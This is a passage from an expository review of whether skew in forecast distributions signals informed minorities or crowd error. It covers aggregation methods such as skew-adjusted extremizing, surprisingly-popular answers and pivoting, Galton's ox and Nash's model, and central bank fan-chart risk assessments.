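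The two methods fell on different sides of 50% for 28 questions in each set. The skew-adjusted mean was right on 20 of the 28 geopolitical questions, which would be fairly unlikely by chance. On general knowledge it was right on 17 and wrong on 11, which could easily be luck. The stronger evidence there is the coefficient c, which was about 4.5 times its standard error. (For geopolitics, it was 5.3 times.)

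These numbers probably overstate how many independent events there were. The 20 geopolitical questions on which the methods differed most include three pairs with identical wording, such as two on whether Viktor Yanukovych would leave office as president of Ukraine. Because the division into ten parts was random, the training and test questions also came from the same tournaments and the same kinds of forecaster. The test therefore doesn't show how well the coefficients would work in a later tournament or with a different crowd.

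Much of the improvement on general knowledge did not come from skew. The mean forecast was above 50% for about three quarters of the statements, perhaps because the false ones were true facts with a word or two changed and still sounded plausible. The extremized mean corrects for this bias with an intercept fitted to past outcomes, and it favours "true" only when the mean exceeds about 63%. Martinie and colleagues had also used past outcomes to extremize the mean, but without an intercept, so their method always moved it away from 50%. Their results imply a Brier score of about 0.163, compared with 0.107 for Powell and colleagues' version. Adding the intercept therefore seems to have helped about six times as much as adding the skew.

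### When the minority is misinformed

The forecasts alone can't always separate informed dissenters from misinformed ones, even if everyone is honest and reasons perfectly. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proved this with two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In their model, two thirds of people give "yes" a probability of 67% on both questions, and the other third give it 17%. Both questions therefore produce the same mean and skew, even though their correct answers differ.

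With the Good Judgment coefficients, the skew-adjusted mean falls on the minority's side, giving "yes" a probability of about 5% on both questions. That is a good forecast for Philadelphia and a terrible one for Columbia. No choice of coefficients can get both right, so the method can at best be right more often than not.

A few joke answers can greatly distort the result. Suppose 100 people's forecasts follow a beta distribution with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 points. There is no excess skew, and the formula gives 11%. Replacing three of the 100 people with pranksters who enter 100% raises the mean only to 42%, but it raises the formula's result to 73%. Because of the cube root, even a slight skew has a large effect. Powell and colleagues compare the cube root's effect, very approximately, to a step that depends only on the direction of the skew. Anyone using the method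 on an open website would need to remove joke answers first.

The correction for the limits of the scale is also approximate, because the forecasts of a crowd without a minority needn't follow a beta distribution. Baron and colleagues, for example, assume that errors are symmetric in log odds. If a crowd's log odds follow a normal curve with a mean of −2 (a probability of 12%) and a standard deviation of 1, the excess skewness is about 0.37, even though there is no separate minority. With the Good Judgment coefficients, that much excess skewness multiplies the combined odds by nine.

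So the skew term may do something other than detect minorities. Including it in the geopolitical regression increased the extremizing slope, b, from 3.4 to 4.9. Powell and colleagues interpret this to mean that an analyst can extremize more boldly when no informed minority disagrees. But in a crowd like the one just described, the skew term would pull low averages back up and high averages back down, partly canceling the larger b. Some of the improvement may then come from a better-shaped extremizing curve.

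Timing can also create a tail. On a question that stays open for months, the dissenters may have seen the latest news, or they may have forecast before it and never updated. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, address this by giving more weight to forecasts made since the crowd's views last seem to have shifted.

Powell and colleagues accept that they have found only an association between skew and outcomes, which informed minorities may not explain. They argue that if minorities are misinformed, this will show up as a negative c in past data. That works in a field where minorities are usually misinformed, but it doesn't help with an occasional misinformed minority in a field where they are usually well informed, because c is the same for every question. The Good Judgment data include individuals' records, which would allow a more direct check. If informed minorities do explain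 the association, people in the tail on one question should have been unusually accurate on others, at least on related topics. Powell and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Asking people what others will say

A more direct way to find an informed minority is to ask people to predict one another's answers. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) gives an example with two weather forecasters. The first gives rain a 70% chance and expects the second to say 30%. The second says 30% and expects the first to say the same. If one of them has all of the other's information and more, it must be the first, who correctly predicts the second's forecast and still disagrees with it.

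Prelec and colleagues applied this idea to crowds by choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted. In their model of the Philadelphia question, 67% of people would say "yes" if the city were not the capital and 95% if it were. People don't know which is the case, so they predict a share between the two. The actual share is 67%, lower than predicted, so the method picks "no". For Columbia, the corresponding shares are 17% and 67%, so the actual 67% is higher than predicted and the method picks "yes". Asking people to predict the crowd's answers separates two cases that the forecasts alone could not.

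They tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia.

Other methods produce a probability instead of a verdict. Pivoting asks each person for a probability and for a prediction of the average probability that others will give. If the average forecast is 30% and the average prediction is 25%, private information seems to have raised people's forecasts by more than they expected it to raise others'. Minimal pivoting adds the five-point gap to the average, giving 35%. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, adds twice the gap, giving 40%. He shows that, if his model of shared and private information is right, this is the largest such adjustment that should never do worse than the plain mean in large crowds.

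Martinie and colleagues instead weight each person's forecast in proportion to its distance from that person's prediction of the average forecast, so someone who expects to match the average exactly gets no weight. They then extremize the weighted average with a fixed a of 2.5.

Several of these methods have been tested on the same 500 science statements, so their Brier scores can be compared. The scores for pivoting come from the errors Rilling reports at each level of difficulty, and the score for weighting by expected disagreement comes from its reported gain over the plain mean.

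| Method | Asks about others' answers? | Needs past outcomes? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | No | No | 0.171 |
| Minimal pivoting | Yes | No | 0.147 |
| Neutral pivoting | Yes | No | 0.128 |
| Extremized mean | No | Yes | 0.107 |
| Weighting by expected disagreement, extremized | Yes | No | 0.105 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | No | Yes | 0.098 |

The skew-adjusted mean has the best score, but it had the advantage of being fitted to about 450 statements with known answers. Even the extremized mean, which ignores skew, beats both kinds of pivoting here, largely because its fit corrects for the fact that too many statements sound true. Weighting by expected disagreement comes close to the skew-adjusted mean without using any past outcomes. It would be interesting to test it with a fitted intercept.

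These methods require a longer survey. Pivoting needs two answers per question instead of one. Martinie and colleagues asked for four: a verdict, a probability, and predictions of other people's verdicts and probabilities. With 100 statements, each participant gave 400 answers for a flat payment of $4. Researchers also can't collect predictions about others after a survey has closed, whereas they can calculate skew from any archive of individual forecasts. People who want a particular answer to win can cheat by predicting that few others will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people in a way that rewards honest answers to discourage this.

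The extra question doesn't always help. When Martinie and colleagues tried their method on forecasts of college basketball games, it did no better than pivoting or an extremized mean, perhaps because the crowd contained no real experts.

Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, use people's predictions of the average forecast to decide which way to extremize. They estimate the crowd's shared starting belief and move the average away from that instead of from 50%. Someone with no private information should forecast the shared belief and expect others' forecasts to average to it too, so the shared belief is roughly the point where people's own forecasts equal their predictions of the average.

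Of 908 tasks, most of them true-or-false science statements, the average was on the wrong side of 50% in 284. Extremizing away from 50% therefore moved the forecast in the right direction in 624 tasks, while Peker and Wilkening's method did so in 701. Their method improved accuracy on science and state capitals but made little difference on art prices and American football trivia. It also had better overall Brier scores than four other methods that use forecasters' predictions about other forecasters, including minimal pivoting and weighting by expected disagreement. The comparison did not include the skew-adjusted mean.

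Nobody else seems to have published a test of the skew-adjusted mean on new questions either. Hassoun and colleagues, two of whom helped develop it, had 650 Metaculus questions suitable for such a test. They used a weighted median instead and mentioned the skew-adjusted mean as a possible extension of their method.

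## Skew across numerical estimates as a sign of shared error

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. The statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected several slips. The quartiles were 1,162 and 1,236 pounds around a median of 1,208, which gives a Bowley skewness of −0.24. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, which was exactly the mean guess and 11 pounds below the median.

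Each visitor gave only one number, so all of this skew was across people. Such skew matters when choosing between the mean and the median, and some researchers think it also shows whether the whole crowd's estimate is too high or too low.

### Why estimates are skewed

People often misjudge quantities by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. If a jar holds 1,000 beans and people are as likely to guess 500 as 2,000, the high guesses miss by twice as much as the low ones, which produces a right tail. The floor at zero has a similar effect, since nobody can guess more than 1,000 too low. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* attributes the pattern to people mentally representing numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (2020) approximates such guesses with a log-normal distribution, in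 which the logarithms of the guesses follow a normal curve.

Anchoring on a typical value can skew a crowd's estimates in either direction. If an ox is unusually heavy and most people notice, the guesses that stay near the weight of an ordinary ox form a left tail.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, examined 15,455 sets of forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found about as many left-skewed sets as right-skewed ones.

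### When the median beats the mean

Suppose a large crowd's guesses are log-normal, and their logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median and geometric mean of the guesses are both e^μ, but the ordinary mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). With σ = 1, about two thirds of the guesses lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median, and the ordinary mean is 65% above it. If people are as likely to overestimate by any given factor as to underestimate by it, the median and geometric mean are right and the ordinary mean is 65% too high.

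When a small crowd's estimates are log-normally distributed, the geometric mean is slightly better than the median, whose random error (in logarithms) is about 25% larger. The median is safer when some answers may be mistakes, since a single guess of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The median also has a democratic justification, which *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) sets out. With an odd number of people, it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low.

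The case for the geometric mean assumes that errors cancel on a ratio scale. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states explicitly that this requires the errors in the logarithms to average zero and be uncorrelated between people. But people tend to underestimate large quantities, as they also did in the experiments in *Crowd control*. In the example with σ = 1, if the median guess is 40% too low, the mean is only about 1% too low, because the high guesses happen to raise it enough to nearly offset the bias.

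Perhaps for this reason, the median has no consistent advantage. In an experiment with jars, *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions* found the mean and median about equally accurate and the geometric mean slightly worse. *Human biases in body measurement estimation* (Martynov et al., 2020) found only a marginal difference between the mean and median for guesses of people's height and weight.

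In the economic forecasts, the median was closer than the mean in 50.4% of cases, and their average errors were 19% and 20% respectively. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari still prefer the median, partly because it always does at least as well as half the forecasters, whereas the mean beat a majority in only 67% of cases. The median therefore has an advantage in rank, but it is hardly more accurate. The choice matters mostly when guesses differ by large factors. When log-normally distributed forecasts of the level of GDP differ by only about 2%, their mean and median are 0.02% apart.

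### How an unusual ox skews a crowd

Galton suspected that the left skew at Plymouth arose because the competitors used only a few different formulas for judging weight, but he admitted he knew too little psychology to be sure. Nash (2014) proposed a more detailed explanation, the augmented quincunx model, in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*. Galton had built the quincunx, a board on which balls bounce left or right as they fall through rows of pins. In Nash's version, each ball represents a judge and each row represents a cue, such as the height of the ox or how far its ribs show.

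The model works as follows, with numbers added for illustration:

1. The judges know from experience that a typical ox weighs 1,000 pounds, and they start from that figure.
2. The ox has ten cues. Each adds 20 pounds to the typical weight or subtracts 20, and together they give the true weight.
3. Each judge classifies every cue as heavier or lighter than typical, and is right 80% of the time.
4. The judge adds 20 pounds for each "heavier" and subtracts 20 for each "lighter".

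If five cues point up and five down, the ox weighs 1,000 pounds. Misreadings are then as likely to raise a guess as to lower it, so the guesses are symmetric around the truth. If all ten cues point up, the ox weighs 1,200 pounds and every misreading lowers the guess by 40. Judges misread two cues on average, so their mean guess is 1,120 pounds, which is 80 too low. About 11% of judges make no mistakes and guess 1,200, the highest possible guess. About 3% misread at least five cues and guess 1,000 or less, so the guesses have a left tail. For an unusually light ox, the guesses would have a right tail and their mean would be too high.

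Nash (2017), in *Sequential sampling, magnitude estimation, and the wisdom of crowds*, derives the general formulas. Let C be the number of cues, v the weight of each, t the number pointing up minus the number pointing down, and p the probability of reading a cue correctly. Then

mean guess = typical value + (2p − 1)tv

variance, σ² = 4Cp(1 − p)v²

skewness coefficient = −2(2p − 1)tv/(Cσ)

truth − mean guess = 2(1 − p)tv.

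For the 1,200-pound ox, the skewness is −0.47. The skewness and the error have opposite signs whenever p is between 50% and 100%. Complete novices, with p = 50%, guess symmetrically around 1,000 pounds however heavy the ox is, so their skewness is zero regardless of their error.

In this model the long tail points away from the truth, but it points towards it when there is an informed minority. The same model can produce both patterns if judges differ in skill. The table shows three crowds judging the 1,200-pound ox. Experts read 90% of cues correctly and novices read 50% correctly.

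| Crowd | Mean guess | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads 80% of cues correctly | 1,120 | −0.47 |
| Four experts to every novice | 1,128 | −1.33 |
| Four novices to every expert | 1,032 | +0.28 |

All three crowds guess too low, but the last is skewed right because the experts are now the minority. Applying Nash's rule to the last crowd would lower its estimate, which is already 168 pounds too low.

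The formulas also imply that skew is redundant if the analyst knows the typical value and how skilled the judges are. The first crowd's mean is 120 pounds above the typical weight. Dividing 120 by 2p − 1, or 0.6, gives the correct difference of 200 pounds without using the skew. In a crowd of equally skilled judges, skew adds information only when the analyst doesn't know what value the judges started from.

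### The test on 3,053 surveys

Nash tested the model on six sets of US economic forecasts, three from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and three from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. For each survey he calculated the skewness of the economists' forecasts and the collective error, which is the outcome minus the mean forecast. The model predicts a negative correlation between the two.

| Survey | Variable | Number of surveys | Correlation | One-sided p-value |
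|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Forecasters, 1969–2011 | Nominal GDP growth | 809 | −0.111 | 0.001 |
| | Growth in housing starts | 818 | −0.011 | 0.376 |
| | Unemployment | 819 | −0.027 | 0.217 |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 2004–2011 | GDP growth | 287 | −0.163 | 0.003 |
| | Inflation | 161 | −0.011 | 0.445 |
| | Unemployment | 159 | −0.372 | <0.001 |

All six correlations have the predicted sign, but only three are statistically significant. The p-values also overstate the strength of the evidence because they assume that the surveys are independent, although the Professional Forecasters predict each outcome at up to five horizons. The *Wall Street Journal* data cover only eight years, and a single deep recession may account for much of the result for unemployment.

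Weak correlations don't rule out the model, however, because noise in the skewness coefficient could hide much of a real relationship. The Survey of Professional Forecasters had about 37 economists on average, which gives the coefficient a standard error of around 0.4. The *Wall Street Journal* survey had about 55, which gives a standard error of around 0.3. The skewness in the ox example was only slightly larger, at 0.47 in absolute value.

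Nash also found that the economists underestimated unusually high outcomes and overestimated unusually low ones. The correlations between the error and the outcome's distance from its average ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. Perfectly rational forecasters would show the same pattern, because nobody can foresee everything that makes an outcome unusual. If rational forecasts explain 20% of the variance in outcomes, their errors have a correlation of 0.89 with the outcomes. The relationship between skew and error is therefore the more informative test, even though these correlations look like much stronger support.

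The model also predicts that the spread of forecasts does not depend on how unusual the outcome is, but in five of the six sets the spread was larger for unusual outcomes. Nash suggests that a mixture of experts and novices could explain this, since only the experts would move away from the typical value.

### Separating short-range from long-range forecasts

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, objected that Nash had mixed forecasts for the current quarter with forecasts for up to a year ahead. They took nominal GDP forecasts from the same Philadelphia survey, extended the data to 2019 and analysed three horizons separately. The rank correlation between skewness and error was 0.008 for the current quarter, −0.03 for two quarters ahead and −0.12 for four quarters ahead. None of these correlations was significant at the 5% level (the p-values were 0.91, 0.62 and 0.09). They concluded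 that skew offers no information about the crowd's error.

Pooling forecasts from different horizons can create a false correlation between skew and error. Suppose year-ahead forecasts tend to be left-skewed and too low, while current-quarter forecasts are symmetric and unbiased. Pooling them would make left skew look like a sign of underestimation, even if skew didn't predict error at either horizon.

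This requires the average skew to differ between horizons, though, and Reia and Fontanari found that the horizon had little effect on skew. It did strongly affect the size of the errors, which were about three times as large a year ahead as in the current quarter. Pooling therefore gives the year-ahead forecasts, where the correlation was strongest, more influence on the result. If errors two quarters ahead are twice those for the current quarter, and skew is similar at all three horizons, pooling their correlations gives about −0.06, roughly half of Nash's figure for nominal GDP. Pooling the horizons in the newer data would show directly whether Nash's correlation returns.

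Both studies test the same central prediction, but Nash used GDP growth rates and Reia and Fontanari used levels of GDP. The choice doesn't affect the skew of a single survey if every growth rate is calculated from the same earlier level. It can affect the errors, because when statisticians broaden the definition of GDP, they raise past levels much more than past growth rates. A good forecast from the 1970s could then look too low compared with the revised level.

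The reanalysis also had limited power. With about 200 surveys per horizon, a true correlation of −0.11 would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. The null results are therefore compatible with an effect as large as the one Nash reported for nominal GDP. They also don't apply to the *Wall Street Journal* surveys, which produced two of his three significant results.

Even if the correlation of −0.11 is real, using skew to correct the mean would reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error by only about 0.6%, which would have almost no practical value.

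In their larger study, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari found a correlation of just 0.03 between the size of the skewness and the size of the error. They therefore tested whether crowds with more skewed estimates are less accurate, but not whether the direction of skew indicates the direction of the error. They also used percentage errors, which become very large when an outcome such as inflation is close to zero. They took the result as evidence against the idea that individual errors cancel out, but skewed errors can cancel, as they did in the guesses of the ox's weight.

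### Later tests

Nash's 2017 paper reports a laboratory test in which 32 students estimated the areas of 210 circles and learned the true area after each guess. As predicted, the mean guess tended to be too low when the guesses were left-skewed and too high when they were right-skewed. The regression results imply a correlation of about −0.46 between skewness and error. The correlation was only about −0.15 for the more accurate half of the students, which suggests that skewness is less informative in the more accurate groups that analysts would prefer to consult.

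Nash then used the relationship from 209 circles to correct the mean guess for the remaining circle. This improved accuracy for groups of every size. His fitted curves imply that the error fell by roughly 20% for the full group of 32 students, but only by about 3% for the best-performing groups of about a dozen.

The skew-based estimate was compared with the plain mean. Because the students overestimated small circles and underestimated large ones, an analyst could also have corrected the mean by moving it further from the average circle size, as in extremizing. A harder test would be whether skew improves on that correction.

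Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2021), in *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises*, found apparently the opposite of Nash's result. They studied 43 US indicators from 1997 to 2016, measuring skew as the mean forecast minus the median. When the mean was above the median, the published figure also tended to exceed the median. Skew predicted these surprises out of sample too, and the pattern held in continental Europe, the UK and Japan. They attribute it to forecasters who usually stay near the consensus but make bold forecasts, which can bring publicity, when they believe they have better information.

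The two results are compatible, because Félix and colleagues measured surprises from the median and Nash measured errors from the mean. Suppose a few high forecasts pull the mean up to 2.2% while the median is 2.0%, and outcomes in such cases average 2.1%. The outcomes are above the median, as Félix and colleagues found, and below the mean, as Nash's model predicts. The high forecasts deserve some weight, but less than the mean gives them. If outcomes averaged 2.2%, the mean would already account fully for the skew. The high forecasts would deserve extra weight only if outcomes averaged more than 2.2%.

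## Do the skews stated by central banks and economists predict outcomes?

The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show probability bands that widen into the future. When the Bank sees more risk of high inflation than of low, it makes the fan wider above the most likely path than below it. Central banks call this lopsidedness the balance of risks. The balance of risks allows the most direct test of stated skew, because the banks publish it before anyone knows the outcome.

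### How a bank puts a risk into a forecast

*How informative are central bank assessments of macroeconomic risks?* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2011) quotes the Bank of England's example of how skew arises. In 1997, several British building societies became banks and made windfall payments to their members. The Bank's central forecast assumed that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year. The Bank thought people were much more likely to spend more than this than to spend less, so it saw an upward risk to its forecast of consumer spending.

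The Bank measures skew by the gap between the mean and the mode and draws the fan from the two-piece normal distribution described earlier. In February 2002, its forecast of inflation two years ahead had a mode of 2.16% and a mean of 2.56%. Inflation was 2.30%, above the mode as the skew had indicated, but closer to the mode than to the mean. In May 1998, its forecast for the current quarter had a downward skew, with a mode of 2.83% and a mean of 2.74%, but inflation was 2.94%.

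Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, used the same method from 1999 to 2006 and then switched to symmetric fan charts. Other central banks gave less detail. When Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld surveyed them, the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) stated only the direction of the risks.

A fan chart is a single distribution, so its skew counts as within-forecaster skew. But a committee has to agree on the chart, and Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld suggest that the skew may sometimes accommodate members who reject the central forecast. The skew would then be closer to cross-forecaster skew, and testing whether it predicts outcomes would partly test whether that minority was well informed.

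### The record of the two banks

*How informative are macroeconomic risk forecasts?* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2008) examined the Bank of England's forecasts from February 1998 to August 2007, for the current quarter and each of the next eight. If the stated skew was right, the mean should have had a smaller average squared error than the mode. Instead, the mode did better at eight of the nine horizons and tied at the other. The root-mean-square error for the current quarter was 0.16 points for the mode and 0.17 for the mean, and eight quarters ahead it was 0.45 for the mode and 0.52 for the mean.

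Three of the forecasts listed in the study, all from 1998, account for about 60% of the difference in squared errors between the mean and the mode at the longest horizon. In all three, the mean was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points above the mode, and inflation came in 0.4 to 0.8 points below the mode. The Bank later explained that its main fear at the time had been a sharp fall in sterling, which had not happened by the spring of 2000. Without those three forecasts, the mode's typical error eight quarters ahead would have been 7% smaller than the mean's, instead of 14%.

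A forecaster can judge a risk correctly even if it doesn't materialize. If the Bank had correctly given sterling a one-in-five chance of a sharp fall, its warning would still have looked mistaken four times out of five. If it had correctly identified three independent risks with that probability, there would still have been a 51% chance that none of them materialized.

However, inflation landed on the side of the mode that the Bank indicated in only 36% of its 194 skewed forecasts across all horizons. The forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 194 independent tests. The results also depend heavily on a few reports. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld found that the slope of the misses on the stated gaps was −0.06 for forecasts from August 2001 onwards, but −1.72 when they started three reports later.

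Their 2011 study extended the Bank's record to 2010 and added 27 Riksbank forecasts. It used the mode regression described earlier, in which a slope of 1 means the stated skew is right on average and a slope of 0 means it doesn't predict the misses. The table shows the estimated slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

| Quarters ahead | Bank of England | Riksbank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 (0.61) | 1.08 (1.68) |
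| 1 | 0.05 (0.39) | −3.97 (2.27) |
| 2 | 0.13 (0.26) | 1.64 (2.02) |
| 3 | −0.10 (0.24) | 1.95 (1.37) |
| 4 | −0.52 (0.21) | 0.47 (1.05) |
| 5 | −1.02 (0.29) | 1.97 (1.09) |
| 6 | −0.30 (0.26) | 1.29 (0.80) |
| 7 | 0.08 (0.19) | 0.27 (1.13) |
| 8 | 0.71 (0.21) | – |

For the Bank of England, the data reject a slope of 1 at every horizon except the longest. The slope at that horizon is 0.71, but this estimate depends on analysing all the horizons together. When Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld analysed eight-quarter forecasts separately, the slope was −0.46, with a standard error of 0.62.

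The Riksbank's slopes are positive at seven of the eight horizons, but they are too imprecise to show whether its skew was informative. Dropping just the first forecast at each horizon changed the slope at seven quarters from 0.27 to −1.06.

In the journal version, Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2012) report no significant evidence that risk assessments by the Bank of England or the Riksbank were systematically related to the bank's forecast errors. This is evidence against the predictive value of the Bank of England's stated skews, but the Riksbank result mostly reflects a record of only seven years.

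In the 2008 study, the slopes were negative at eight of nine horizons, which suggested that the Bank's skew might point in the wrong direction. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld expected a longer record to suggest that the skew was merely uninformative. In the later study, which also used a different statistical method, only five of the nine slopes were negative, but eight were still negative when they considered only the direction of the risks. There is therefore little reason to move a forecast towards the Bank's stated risks, but it seems too early to recommend moving it away from them.

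None of this tests whether the skewed fan was a better distribution overall. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld cite a study by Mitchell and Hall (2005) that compared the Bank's skewed one-year-ahead forecasts with symmetric equivalents and could not reject the hypothesis that they were equally accurate. This is unsurprising, because detecting even a correct skewness of 0.50 in the log score would take hundreds of independent outcomes.

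### Why the stated risks may have failed

One possible explanation is that policy prevented the risks from materializing. If a central bank sees an upward risk to inflation and raises interest rates, inflation may end up below the central forecast. The warning would then have misled anyone who used it to predict inflation, even though it was useful to the bank.

If this explanation is right, stated skew should predict best at short horizons, because interest rates take time to affect inflation. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld tested whether the slopes in the table fell as the horizon lengthened, and found that they rose by 0.05 per quarter for the Bank and 0.24 for the Riksbank, though neither trend was significant. A trend through eight or nine imprecise slopes is weak evidence, but the Bank's short-horizon forecasts are more informative. Its slopes one and two quarters ahead are close to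 0 and significantly below 1, even though policy has had little time to act. Policy may still have mattered at longer horizons, especially for the Riksbank, whose forecasts until mid-2005 assumed that interest rates would not change.

The short-horizon results are also evidence against the idea that forecasters use skew to reflect late news, such as a jump in oil prices after they have settled the central forecast. If they did, the skew should have predicted forecast errors best in the current quarter.

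Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld also considered whether the skew was a signal about interest rates. A bank may not want to publish a forecast far from its inflation target, since that would suggest its policy was wrong. It could instead publish a forecast slightly above target and add an upward risk. Stated skew would then tend to be positive when the central forecast was above target, but they found no significant correlation for either bank.

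The simplest explanation is that the skew of inflation is too hard to forecast. A bank has to find a cause whose risks are unbalanced, estimate the imbalance and work out its effect on inflation. The usual causes include exchange rates and oil prices, for which even the mean is hard to predict. Skew might be easier to judge when it comes from a single identifiable decision. If a government is considering a rise in sales tax but will probably reject it, the most likely inflation rate excludes the effect of the rise, while the mean includes part of it. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld accept that risk forecasts could work in such cases, and perhaps for output growth in recessions.

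### Asymmetry in surveys of economists

Surveys of professional forecasters provide many distributions in each round instead of one, each reported as a histogram. Nash and later researchers used the spacing between economists' point forecasts, but the histograms also show the skew within each economist's forecast.

Andrade, Ghysels and Idier (2012), in *Tails of Inflation Forecasts and Tales of Monetary Policy*, used these histograms to measure the risks of very low and very high inflation separately. According to Knüppel (2012), in *Discussion of "Tails of inflation forecasts and tales of monetary policy"*, they fitted a smooth curve, the beta distribution, to each economist's histogram and calculated the curve's asymmetry from its quantiles. They added this asymmetry to a regression of inflation on the forecasts and found that it helped to predict inflation. Changes in asymmetry also affected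 the interest rates that central banks set.

This is the most favourable evidence that economists' stated skew contains information beyond their central forecasts. It doesn't necessarily contradict the Bank of England results, since an average over many economists may be less noisy than one committee's judgement. But researchers usually fit regressions of this kind to the entire record, so a significant coefficient shows that skew and later inflation were related, not that someone who knew only the past could have used the relationship to improve a forecast. The interest-rate result also makes the policy explanation more plausible. If central banks respond to the same risks that economists see, stated skew may predict policy better than it predicts inflation.

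In *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022) used machine learning to estimate how far survey forecasts depart systematically from what public information implies. They found that forecasters rely too heavily on their own judgement and swing between optimism and pessimism. These are errors in the central forecast, which an economist can make even with a symmetric distribution. They therefore don't show whether stated skew is informative, although the paper is sometimes cited as further evidence that it is.

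### Skew in 4,624 euro-area forecasts

A much larger analysis suggests that the skew in economists' histograms is usually slight. In *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024, since updated with data to 2026), Vansteenberghe calculated the Bowley skewness of 4,624 one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from 111 quarterly rounds of the ECB's survey. Each round had 30 to 63 forecasters, and in 92 rounds the average skewness was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

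The other 19 rounds are more than the five or six or so that would appear skewed at the 5% level by chance if the true average were always zero. An average near zero can also hide individual differences, because one economist's upward risk may cancel another's downward risk.

For each additional percentage point by which a forecaster's mean exceeded the ECB's 2% target, their Bowley skewness was 0.0128 higher on average. This difference was about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The relationship also held among forecasters answering in the same round, so it didn't come only from periods when everyone expected high inflation.

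The effect is tiny, however. If a forecaster's quartiles are one point apart, an increase of 0.0128 in skewness moves the median by less than a hundredth of a point relative to the quartiles. The mean explains only 1.1% of the variation in individual skewness (R² = 0.011). Vansteenberghe interprets most of the rest as noise. It could also reflect risks unrelated to the distance from target, and only a comparison with later inflation could separate those risks from noise.

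The relationship doesn't always run in the same direction. In the US survey before 2012, economists who expected inflation further above 2% gave slightly more left-skewed forecasts, perhaps because they expected the Federal Reserve to bring inflation down. After the Federal Reserve announced a numerical inflation objective in January 2012, the relationship was close to zero.

### What Asymmetry Coherence measures

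Because individual skew is so noisy, Vansteenberghe proposes an index called Asymmetry Coherence, which gives skew more weight when it points in the same direction as the central forecast. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the distance of the median forecast from the target, and the average Bowley skewness.
2. Divide each by its interquartile range over time, and apply the hyperbolic tangent function, which squeezes it to between −1 and 1 without changing its sign. Call the results q for the median and a for the skewness.
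3. Combine them as

AC = (q + a)/2 × (1 + qa)/2.

The first factor is the average of the two signals. The second, the "coherence weight", is above one half when the signals have the same sign and below one half when they have opposite signs.

| Forecast | q | a | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above target, skewed right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Above target, symmetric | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Above target, skewed left | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.06 |
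| On target, skewed right | 0 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

The index can therefore be high when there is no skew. A symmetric forecast above target scores about twice as high as a right-skewed forecast centred on the target. The index may suit a central bank that wants to know whether inflation is likely to exceed its target, but the balance of risks usually concerns outcomes above and below the central forecast.

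In the euro-area data, the index has a correlation of 0.92 with its median component and 0.53 with average skewness. The median component alone accounts for about 85% of the index's variation, so skew can explain at most the remaining 15%. That remainder is useful only if it predicts something, and Vansteenberghe does not test whether the index predicts inflation better than the median does.

A simulation of 500 artificial economies overstates the support for the index on this point. Its measure of the "true direction" of risk was the index itself, calculated without noise, and so already included the median. The index tracked this measure with an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for raw skewness.

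Vansteenberghe also observes that changes in skew came before shifts in the median forecast. If this pattern is regular, skew could be useful for predicting which way economists will revise their forecasts, even if it doesn't predict the final forecast error. A test would be to predict each forecaster's next revision from their current skew, controlling for their current median and previous revision.

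### Skew that comes from the questionnaire

A histogram can make a symmetric forecast look skewed, depending on where the forecast falls within the bins. Suppose an economist's forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 2.2% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The survey asks for probabilities in half-point bins, and the analyst spreads each probability evenly across its bin. The calculated Bowley skewness is then −0.08. If the economist raises the mean to 2.3%, the calculated skewness becomes +0.08, although the forecast is still symmetric.

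With a standard deviation of 0.6, the error shrinks to about 0.01 in either direction, which is still about as large as the average effect of moving a forecast one point further from the target. Such errors partly cancel across many forecasters with different means, but not when most of the means cluster around the same value.

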